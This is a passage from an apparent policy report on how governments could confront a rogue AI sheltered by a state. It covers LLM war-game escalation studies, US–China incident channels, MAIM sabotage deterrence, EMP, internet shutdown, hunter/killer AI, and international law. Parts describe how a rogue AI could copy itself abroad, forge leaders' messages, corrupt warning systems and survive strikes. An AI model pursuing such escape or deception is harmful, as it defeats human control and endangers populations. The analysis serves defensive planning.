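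At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, one intended for limited military use, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models never used any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate in response more often than to comply, and conflicts escalated faster when opponents found each other's threats credible.

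GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and won none of them, but it became much more aggressive when a game had a fixed end, and won three-quarters of those. A deadline works somewhat like a coming shift in power, because a player who expects to lose has to act before either one arrives.

Payne's games followed several years of similar work. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, from a calm start, after an invasion and after a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even from the calm start, though they rarely used nuclear weapons.

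Another 2024 study, *Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, put teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had models simulate the same teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed on many choices but differed significantly on particular actions and in overall strategy.

In 2025 Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter reused Rivera's design for *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They found that two simple changes requiring no technical skill substantially reduced escalation, and concluded that calls to keep such models out of national security work were premature. Their result also means that the escalation in the earlier games came partly from how the researchers had set up the models. An army could change a model's instructions to get calmer advice, but someone else could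 just as easily make the advice more aggressive.

These games can't show how likely a real war is. Nobody dies in them, and a model may recognise the situation as a game or imitate the many thrillers and strategy books in its training data. Payne's 21 games are a small sample, with no human players for comparison. OpenAI has since released much more capable models than GPT-5.2. The models also played leaders with full authority, whereas a government is more likely to use AI as an adviser or to let it run particular weapons.

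They provide even less evidence about a rogue AI, because the models were playing roles that researchers had assigned and had no computers of their own to protect. They are useful as a warning to governments on either side of a standoff. A military that plans to take advice from a model should first test it under deadlines, with ambiguous information and with instructions written by several people.

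### Hotlines and the US–China talks

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomacy was too slow. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, recounts that Soviet diplomats in Washington had depended on a telegraph company's messenger to send their reports home. A hotline lets one government tell another that an explosion was an accident or that an attack did not come from its forces. It can't prove that the message is true, and it is useless if the other side doesn't answer, as when China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

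The United States and China are setting up a channel for AI incidents. They held their first dialogue on AI under the current arrangement during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal left out controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

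President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that week. The two governments agreed to hold another round of the dialogue in November and to create "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

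Bessent set out more of the American agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who had warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

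Researchers have proposed ways to fill these gaps. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren conclude from the two countries' long-running military talks about safety at sea that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel used only to share information, with routine messages between emergencies to keep it working.

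Governments could base the threshold on rules that apply to companies. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) suggests a definition of a critical incident that includes stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and a significant loss of control, with a reporting deadline of about 72 hours. That deadline might be reasonable for a company reporting to a regulator, but it is far too slow for two armies that are each wondering whether the other has just attacked. A first message between governments could be useful even if it said only that something is wrong, that the sender did not order it, and that more information will follow within the hour.

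### Human control of nuclear weapons and other major decisions

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi appear to have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

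The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article does not mention military decisions. At the end of November, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

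Even a vague rule could make a standoff slightly safer. If each government believed that the other's nuclear forces would wait for a human decision, it would have less reason to fear an attack caused by a software error. That belief would be hard to establish, because it is almost impossible to verify who makes the decision inside a command bunker. The rule would also do little good if the person had two minutes to decide and only the AI's summary to go on. In the first-strike example, the time available for checking matters more than whether a person makes the final decision.

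In a standoff over a rogue AI, frightened people might launch nuclear missiles after an AI had damaged their warning systems or fed them false reports. This danger is more plausible than a machine launching missiles by itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon, which may well be right if it means a launch by a machine alone.

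### Agreed pauses

Two governments could agree before a crisis that if either reported a suspected rogue AI attack, both would stop offensive cyber operations and keep their drones away from each other's borders for, say, 48 hours while investigators compared evidence. Stock exchanges use a similar pause, halting trading when prices move too fast. American regulators extended these halts to individual shares after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped send the market down and back up within about half an hour.

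A pause gives people time to check alarms, which makes an attack seem less likely. But it also gives X's AI time to grow, and a government that already fears a shift in power may think X wants the 48 hours for that purpose. The pause would be easier to accept if X froze the AI's supply of chips and electricity for the same period. Outsiders could partly check this by watching the data centres for new construction and changes in heat output.

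An AI could also break the pause deliberately, so the two governments should agree beforehand that one attack during the pause does not automatically end it. Otherwise, the AI could restart the confrontation at any time.

### A separate channel to the aiding state

The new US–China channel would be little help if X were a third country. Washington and Beijing could warn each other about a rogue AI in X and still have no reliable way to talk to the government keeping it running. If X had no diplomatic relations with its main opponent, a neutral country could carry messages. Switzerland, for example, has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. In January 2020, after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the United States used the Swiss embassy in Tehran to urge Iran not to escalate.

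The channel would need protection from the AI as well as from ordinary spies. If the AI ran X's communications, it could read an offer to X's president, change it or send a convincing refusal in the president's voice. Officials who wanted to abandon the AI might be unable to say so over any network it could reach. Codes exchanged on paper in advance would help, and so would envoys who meet in person, though meetings are slow.

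Other governments could use such a channel to tell X exactly what they wanted it to stop doing, how they would check that it had stopped, and what they would do in return. They could also tell X that certain military movements were defensive, or give it a few hours to cut the power to a particular building before they considered doing so themselves.

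## Threatening or attacking the computers a rogue AI runs on

If X let the deadline pass, other governments would have to decide whether to cut the power themselves. The most detailed proposal for threatening another country's AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang designed it for a race between great powers in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). It is much better suited to a project that its owners can still stop than to an AI that has already escaped.

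### How MAIM would work

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a country has a reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project even without knowing whether the rival will keep control of the AI. If the rival keeps control, it could dominate every other country. If it loses control, the AI threatens other countries as well as the one that built it.

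Sabotage begins when a country makes a bid for dominance. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. Hendrycks pictures thousands of AIs doing this for months, which would give rivals time to notice and interfere.

A rival would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering that degrades a training run. It could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, then threats against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down.

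Hendrycks and colleagues think this could be stable if governments told each other in advance what would provoke which response, built AI data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of those data centres to tell a dangerous project from a consumer chatbot. Governments would also have to leave their countries' projects vulnerable enough for sabotage to work, which is a lot to ask when AI is one of their most valuable industries.

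MAIM's name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff, but under MAIM states threaten to sabotage a project before it succeeds rather than retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

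The historical evidence that great powers will act is only mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

### Unclear red lines

An AI project is harder to recognize as a threat than a missile launch because it advances in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, adds that a model built to be good at programming will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not its developers wanted that. Developers can also improve a model after its main training in ways they did not foresee. If they don't know how close they are to a red line, foreign spies are unlikely to know either.

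Spies may misread what they see. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines that American officials notice China stockpiling advanced chips and respond by sabotaging what turns out to be a nationwide cloud service. Spies could also miss a better algorithm, because it needs no new buildings. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals.

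Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect one.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone, though, which weakens the example. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that a small act of sabotage can show where the line is. That could work if the other side recognises the sabotage as a warning, but the other side might mistake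 it for the start of a war.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Outsiders can see a chip factory or a huge data centre more easily than they can judge what a model can do. Drawing the line there would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

### Hidden and dispersed computers

Sabotage may slow a determined project without stopping it. Developers watch training runs closely and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the exercises he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but even missile strikes had not yet halted one.

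The number of targets makes physical attacks difficult. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney expect a country under attack to move its AI training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that burying them would be difficult. A country could protect them, but this would take time and money away from research. If it protected them anyway and refused to talk, its rivals would learn something about its intentions.

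Protecting an AI project well could make a crisis more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. A rival would then have no mild way to show it was serious.

### Retaliation

A government planning sabotage also has to consider how the victim might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders who took this seriously might decide that an American lead in AI was less risky than sabotage.

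Mazarr's more basic objection is that the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could expect to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM would make striking first a standing policy. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's AI industry with near paranoia.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race itself would make rivals fear a superintelligence project, and tempt them to attack it, even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Agreed steps and regular talks would at least give rivals something to try before going to war. This argument is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the fear. It is less convincing about false alarms, because a government that has already prepared sabotage can act on a mistaken report much faster than one that has not.

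In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later put numbers on the dispute. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The numbers are one researcher's judgements, but they are useful for showing how much the result depends on every step succeeding. Even someone who gave each step a 75% chance should think the whole sequence more likely to fail than succeed.

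### When the AI is already loose

This debate is mostly about projects that a government could cancel, so it applies only indirectly to a rogue AI in X. The clearest difference is that the event MAIM is supposed to prevent would already have happened. Other governments would be demanding that X give up the AI, which Thomas Schelling called compellence and thought was usually harder than deterrence. X's rulers would have to back down in public, perhaps while the AI still ran part of their air defences.

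Attacks also achieve less once an AI is running. Sabotaging a training run can keep a dangerous AI from existing, at least for a time, but an AI that already exists can survive the destruction of its data centre if its weights are stored anywhere else. If attackers have an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each copy, they have about a 35% chance of eliminating an AI with ten copies in different places, and about a 0.5% chance if it has 50.

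Attackers might still accept those odds, because a set of weights on a disk can't do anything until somebody runs it. Losing its large data centres would leave the AI with fewer running copies and less ability to train a successor. If X could double the surviving compute every six months, it would take six months to recover from losing half and about 20 months to recover from losing 90%. Whether that delay justified a war would depend on whether the attackers could use it, for example to find the other copies or strengthen their own networks. Otherwise they would face the same AI again in less than two years.

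Red lines, on the other hand, are easier to set. Outsiders can often see whether a building still has power a week after they told X what was inside, though they may be unable to judge whether a laboratory is close to superintelligence. A threat tied to whether the power stays on, or to shipments of chips, would meet Abecassis's demand for a line that a government can monitor.

Attribution matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja's argument suggests. The saboteur needs to know whose computers it is attacking and why the AI is there, even though the victim may not need to know who carried out the sabotage. The host might be innocent and might have switched off the servers if asked.

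MAIM also relies on some cooperation that an aided rogue AI would have no reason to offer. The AI would want its servers spread out and well protected, and X could put them next to hospitals to discourage an attack. Inspectors would need X's permission, and X might show them only the buildings it was willing to lose.

The gradual steps give X's rulers time to reconsider, but they also give the AI time to copy itself to another country. A government planning to attack a data centre would first want to identify where the AI would likely go, and warn cloud companies there without alerting the AI. It could hardly do this while also following the advice to announce each step in advance.

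Covert sabotage could help any officials in X who have come to fear the AI but can't say so. If its servers failed, they could call the failure an accident, delay the repairs and end the arrangement without admitting that they had given in to a threat. Delaney includes killing leading AI researchers among the things China might do to an American project. Doing so here would have no comparable benefit, since the AI would already exist, and the researchers killed might be the people best able to explain how to stop it.

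### Measures with global reach

Attacks on X's data centres would not be enough if the AI had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures for that situation. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, assumed that the AI posed an imminent and catastrophic threat and looked for measures that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He left out bombing individual data centres or cutting their power, because these would be hard to do worldwide. He did not consider an AI protected by a government, so the comments below on X are inferences.

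**High-altitude nuclear explosions.** A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. These voltages could damage the AI's computers or the power grid that supplies them. At its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy some small components.

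Computers inside buildings would be better protected. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and Vermeer thinks the materials and design of large data centres may protect their computers especially well. One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000, roughly the area of South Korea. A bigger bomb would not help much. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. There would also have to be a gap between explosions, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

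People in the countries below would lose electricity and communications whether or not their governments had anything to do with the AI. Nuclear-armed states would see something that looked like the start of a nuclear attack. Vermeer also warns that an AI with backups or shielded robots might recover while people still had no power and were less able to fight it than before.

Delaney is more confident that a pulse would work and writes that a small number of explosions could set American AI back by years. The two estimates are closer than they seem, because Delaney counts damage to the power grid, and Vermeer agrees that a pulse might disrupt the grid even if the computers survived. Nobody can settle the question without setting off a weapon. If the AI depended on a few data centres in X, the United States would need far fewer explosions, but it could also cut the power to those buildings,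 which Vermeer prefers wherever the targets are known.

**Shutting down the internet.** Without the internet, copies of a rogue AI would find it harder to spread and to coordinate. Vermeer describes three ways to bring this about:

- *Routing.* Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach. If the biggest backbone companies all withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and Washington would need control of almost all of them at the same moment.
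- *Names.* The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the more practical target. But stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- *Physical connections.* Closing the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks meet, and disabling key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,500 exchange points by one count and over 600 active or planned cables, besides satellites and private links, so some traffic would always get through.

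Losing the internet would hurt every country, since banks, emergency services and factories all depend on it. The AI would still exist, and people would have to hunt it without the internet.

State protection makes this trade-off even worse. X could keep its domestic network running, so the AI would keep its data centres and its links to X's factories while everyone else lost theirs. Disconnecting only X is more promising, because it would involve fewer cables and companies and would make it harder for the AI to attack other countries or send copies abroad. X might still get around the blockade by satellite or through a friendly neighbour, and copies already outside X would keep running.

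**Sending other AI systems after it.** One option, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, is a program that copies itself from machine to machine and uses up computing power so that the rogue AI can't use it. Another is a hunter/killer AI that finds copies of the rogue and deletes them. Both could in principle go wherever the rogue AI went, including into the computers of hospitals and companies in countries that never agreed to let them in. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to be effective than the other two measures, but highly speculative.

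His main doubt is about control, because a hunter independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might not obey its makers, while one with strict limits might lose. An off switch would make digital vermin easier to clean up, but the rogue AI could find the switch and use it. Vermeer also assumed that the hunter would have advanced hacking skills. The Zero Energy results have since made that easier to believe, though they don't show that a hunter could beat an AI that fought back.

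One reason for hope, according to Vermeer, is that the hunter could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue AI relied on whatever computing power it could steal. An aiding state would remove much of that advantage by giving the rogue AI its own data centres.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable. He suggests that they might work better in combination, with a pulse as the last resort, and urges governments to plan together before a crisis so that they can use local measures quickly. This advice still applies if X is helping the AI, but the planners would have to work out what to do about X itself, the country where local measures would matter most.

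### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. This was possibly the first time anyone had targeted commercial data centres in a war. The strikes caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, according to Amazon (quoted in Fortune, 2026). 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* counted about 60 Amazon services out of action in the region. People lost access to services including banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

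Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if a fire or power cut disables one of them. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE at once and impaired another in Bahrain. Standard recovery plans had not allowed for this, and customers were responsible for arranging their own backups further away.

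Amazon expected a prolonged recovery "given the nature of the physical damage involved", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), and services were still disrupted on 11 March. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported that drone attacks disrupted the Bahrain service again later that month, and that Amazon was helping customers move to servers in other parts of the world.

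A few drones put large, modern data centres out of service for days, and having several buildings in one region was not enough protection. This suggests that a government could disrupt a rogue AI by bombing its data centre. But customers who could move their work to another continent kept operating, and a rogue AI could do the same. It would probably prepare better than most companies, since it would have more reason to expect an attack.

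The military benefit to Iran is unclear. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because it handled work for the American military, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain*. The American military does use Amazon's cloud, including for an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it did not disclose whether it was affected by the strikes. The known damage fell mainly on businesses and their customers in two Gulf states.

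Those states were also suffering from Iran's retaliation for American and Israeli strikes on its territory, and Iran threatened other data centres in the region as well. X could respond in the same way if a foreign government bombed the rogue AI's servers. It might be unable to reach the attacker's homeland, but it could probably find a data centre owned by one of the attacker's companies in a nearby country. Governments planning a strike would therefore need to consider how to protect third countries, some of which might have opposed the attack.

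The Gulf strikes are also relevant to the advice to build AI data centres far from cities. Distance would reduce deaths and injuries from an attack, but people would still lose banking services if the same data centre ran them. To avoid that, countries would have to house powerful AI systems in separate buildings from ordinary cloud services. X would have no reason to do so if it thought that serving customers in neighbouring countries helped to deter an attack.

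These strikes were part of a wider war, so they are weak evidence of how a government would react to a single attack on a data centre in peacetime. X might hold back if the attacker had warned it, caused few casualties and made clear that no more strikes would follow. Or it might decide that an attacker willing to bomb one building would soon bomb others.

### From cutting supplies to armed attack

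A government that isn't sure whether X is to blame has good reason to begin with measures it can reverse. The obvious first one is cutting off supplies. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend tracking advanced chips and building location checks into them, although their main concern is terrorists. An export ban doesn't affect the chips X already has, but it becomes more useful as hardware fails and the AI tries to grow. It would therefore work best if governments imposed it before they needed quick results.

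Measures further down the table work faster but are harder to reverse, and several would work better together. For example, a strike on a data centre would achieve more if X's outside links went down at the same time, because the AI would have less chance to send copies abroad. A government would need to determine whether the attack was lawful and whether any treaty authorised it. The entries below combine the sources' findings with inferences about X.

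| Option | What it needs | What it could stop | How X might answer | Can the attacker reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop selling X chips, parts and cloud services | Agreement among the main suppliers, and checks on smuggling | Growth and repairs, but not chips already in X | Smuggle, find new suppliers or seize foreign companies' equipment | Yes, though X may not return to its old suppliers |
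| Cut X's links to the outside internet | Help from cable and network companies and X's neighbours | Many attacks from X and some copying abroad | Use satellites or a friendly neighbour, or damage other countries' cables | Mostly, if the cables are intact |
| Sabotage servers or their power supply in secret | Good intelligence, and access gained well in advance | Work at particular sites, perhaps for months | Repair the damage and hack back, or quietly let the servers stay off | Partly, since broken hardware stays broken |
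| Send a hunter/killer AI | An AI that can beat the rogue AI and still obey orders | Copies on any machine it can enter | Give the rogue AI more compute, or treat the intrusion as an attack | Perhaps not, if its makers can't recall it |
| Shut down the internet worldwide | Control of nearly all backbone companies or all root servers | Some spread and coordination between countries, for a time | Keep its own network running and wait | Yes, but not the harm done meanwhile |
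| Bomb data centres or power stations | Exact locations, weapons that can get through, and readiness for war | Large-scale computing at the sites hit, but not copies elsewhere | Attack data centres, bases or cities, including in third countries | No |
| Explode nuclear weapons at high altitude | Enough warheads, and nuclear-armed states that believe it is not a first strike | Perhaps the power grid and some electronics | Retaliate with nuclear weapons, or ask an ally to | No |

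## What international law already forbids and allows

A government deciding whether it had the right to cut X's cables or bomb a data centre there would find no rule written for a rogue AI. International law gives rights and duties mainly to states and, in some fields, to people and organisations. A rogue AI is none of these, so it cannot break a treaty, owe compensation or claim a right to defend itself. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* treats autonomous hacking software as a tool that people use, not as a separate legal entity. That approach does not work for a rogue AI, because nobody is using it.

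The law can still apply to the states and people who help the AI. Many countries could prosecute an engineer who knowingly kept the AI's servers running, but X is unlikely to prosecute people for carrying out its own policy. Other governments would therefore rely mostly on the rules about what states owe one another. Those rules grew out of disputes over mines, guerrillas and terrorists, so applying them to X requires some inference.

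### The duties of a host state

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, never established who had laid the mines. But in 1949 it held Albania responsible, because a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The court reasoned that Albania must have known about the mines because it had kept a close watch on the channel, yet it had warned nobody.

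The court let Britain rely more heavily on indirect evidence because a victim can't investigate inside another country, but it did not treat control of territory as proof of knowledge. A record of specific warnings to X's ministers would be strong indirect evidence that X knew.

The court also ruled against Britain. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy had swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to collect the mines as evidence, and the court found that this violated Albanian sovereignty. A state with a valid complaint does not automatically gain the right to enter another state's territory and remove the danger itself.

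Lawyers call the host's obligation due diligence. It requires reasonable effort, not success, so a host that tried hard to shut the AI down and failed would not have breached it. Coco and Dias (2023) apply the idea to AI technologies in general in *'Handle with Care'*. However, governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace, as Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) acknowledge in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*.

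### When a state answers for the AI's acts

A state that breaks its duty of due diligence is responsible for its own failure to act, not for the attack itself. Responsibility for the attack would expose it to much stronger responses. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the standard rules in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001).

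Under these articles, a state is responsible for private conduct that it instructs, directs or controls. The ICJ has interpreted control strictly, requiring "effective control" of the specific operation. X could hardly have effective control of a rogue AI, since an AI under such control would be an ordinary state weapon. Instructions are a more plausible basis for holding X responsible. If X asked the AI to attack a neighbour's power grid and the AI agreed, X would have instructed the attack even though it could not have enforced the instruction. X's lawyers might reply that the AI is not a "person or group of persons", the term used in the article.

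A state also becomes responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. The ICJ held that this had turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. Praise alone is not enough. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, concludes that Iran's president would not have made Iran responsible for the October 2023 attacks by congratulating the leader of Hamas on them, as he reportedly did. X's president could therefore welcome an attack by the AI without adopting it.

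The case against X would be stronger if X's own army had built the AI and then lost control of it, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do even when they exceed their orders. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) warns that people worried about AI have paid too little attention to the possibility of a military losing control of its own AI. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that a state should also be responsible for the foreseeable effects of the AI it deploys, whether or not it intended them. On this view, losing control of an AI would be a poor defence for a government that had not tested it.

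It is not settled whether a state must intend to use force to break the ban on it. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, observes that lawyers have paid the question little attention. They had little need to, because a state that fires an ordinary missile usually intends to.

### Why the rule on helping fits badly

The Commission's Article 16, which seems at first to be the obvious rule for an aiding state, makes a state responsible if it knowingly helps another state do something that would be unlawful for either of them. Chatham House (2016) gives examples of help that has raised the question of whether the helper is responsible, such as opening airspace to the forces that invaded Iraq in 2003 and assisting American drone strikes in Yemen and Pakistan.

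But Article 16 covers only help to "another State". A rogue AI is not a state, and international law does not bind it, so its attack is not an internationally wrongful act that X could be helping it commit. The article would be more useful against X's suppliers. If country Y sold X chips knowing that X would breach its own duties by using them to keep the AI running, Y would be helping another state break the law.

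A different rule deals with states that back armed groups. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes sending armed bands to attack another state, or "substantial involvement" in such an attack. In the 1980s the United States argued that Nicaragua had attacked El Salvador by giving rebels there weapons, money, training and safe havens. The ICJ rejected this argument in 1986, ruling that supplying weapons or logistical support might be unlawful but was not an armed attack. Judge Robert Jennings objected that this let a state do almost anything short of attacking directly without facing lawful self-defence.

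The case for using force against a supplier may be stronger when it provides compute than when it provides rifles. A guerrilla force can exist without foreign rifles, but an AI that needs a large data centre can't operate at that scale without one. Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government legal adviser, proposed in 2012 that a victim could use force against anyone whose material support was essential to an attack. X's data centre might meet that test. But Bethlehem's principles are not binding law, and the 1986 judgment still stands.

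| What X does | What X probably answers for | Main difficulty for the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts the AI without knowing | Nothing | X has broken no rule until it learns of the AI |
| Tolerates it | X's own failure to act | Some governments doubt that due diligence is binding in cyberspace |
| Supplies it | The failure to act, and perhaps unlawful intervention or use of force | The ICJ does not treat supplies alone as an armed attack |
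| Fights beside it | Attacks by X's forces, and any attack by the AI that X ordered or adopted | X can say that the AI chose the target itself |

An alliance with the AI would not give X a legal right to fight on the AI's behalf. States may fight in defence of other states that ask for help, but the AI is not a state, so X could claim only to be defending itself.

### When force is lawful

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023) lists three exceptions: the consent of the state concerned, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence.

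If a state is hosting the AI unknowingly, its consent would probably be enough to make foreign action there lawful, and it might welcome the help. If the state is knowingly aiding the AI, the safest legal route would be through the Security Council, which can act against any threat to international peace without first deciding who was responsible for an attack. The Council could order the aiding state to cut the AI's power, impose sanctions or authorise force. It has already required all states to deny support to terrorists (resolution 1373) and to non-state groups seeking weapons of mass destruction (resolution 1540). But any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, so this route is unavailable if the aiding state is one of them or is protected by one.

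That leaves self-defence, which Article 51 of the Charter allows "if an armed attack occurs". Schmitt and Pakkam surveyed what governments have said about when hacking counts as an armed attack. Governments broadly agree that it depends on the operation's scale and effects. Most also follow the ICJ in treating only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks. The United States says any unlawful use of force is enough, and Schmitt and Pakkam found no other government that had publicly taken this position on cyber operations.

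Governments disagree about whether anyone but a state can carry out an armed attack in the legal sense. The United States, Britain, Germany, Denmark, Italy and Poland say yes, and NATO's response to the 11 September 2001 attacks rested on the same view. Brazil and the African Union, which speaks for 55 states, say the attack must be attributable to a state. France agrees with them in principle but made an exception for Islamic State, which it called a "quasi-State". The ICJ has twice suggested that self-defence does not extend to attacks by non-state groups alone, though several of its judges disagreed.

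All of them had groups of people in mind. Tsagourias's argument carries over most easily to an AI. He points out that Article 51 does not say who must commit the attack, and concludes that an armed attack is simply a fact, regardless of who commits it. If so, a victim state would not have to prove that a rogue AI was any kind of legal "actor". Under the view held by Brazil and the African Union, an attack by an AI that no state had sent would not give rise to self-defence, even if it killed thousands.

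### The "unwilling or unable" dispute

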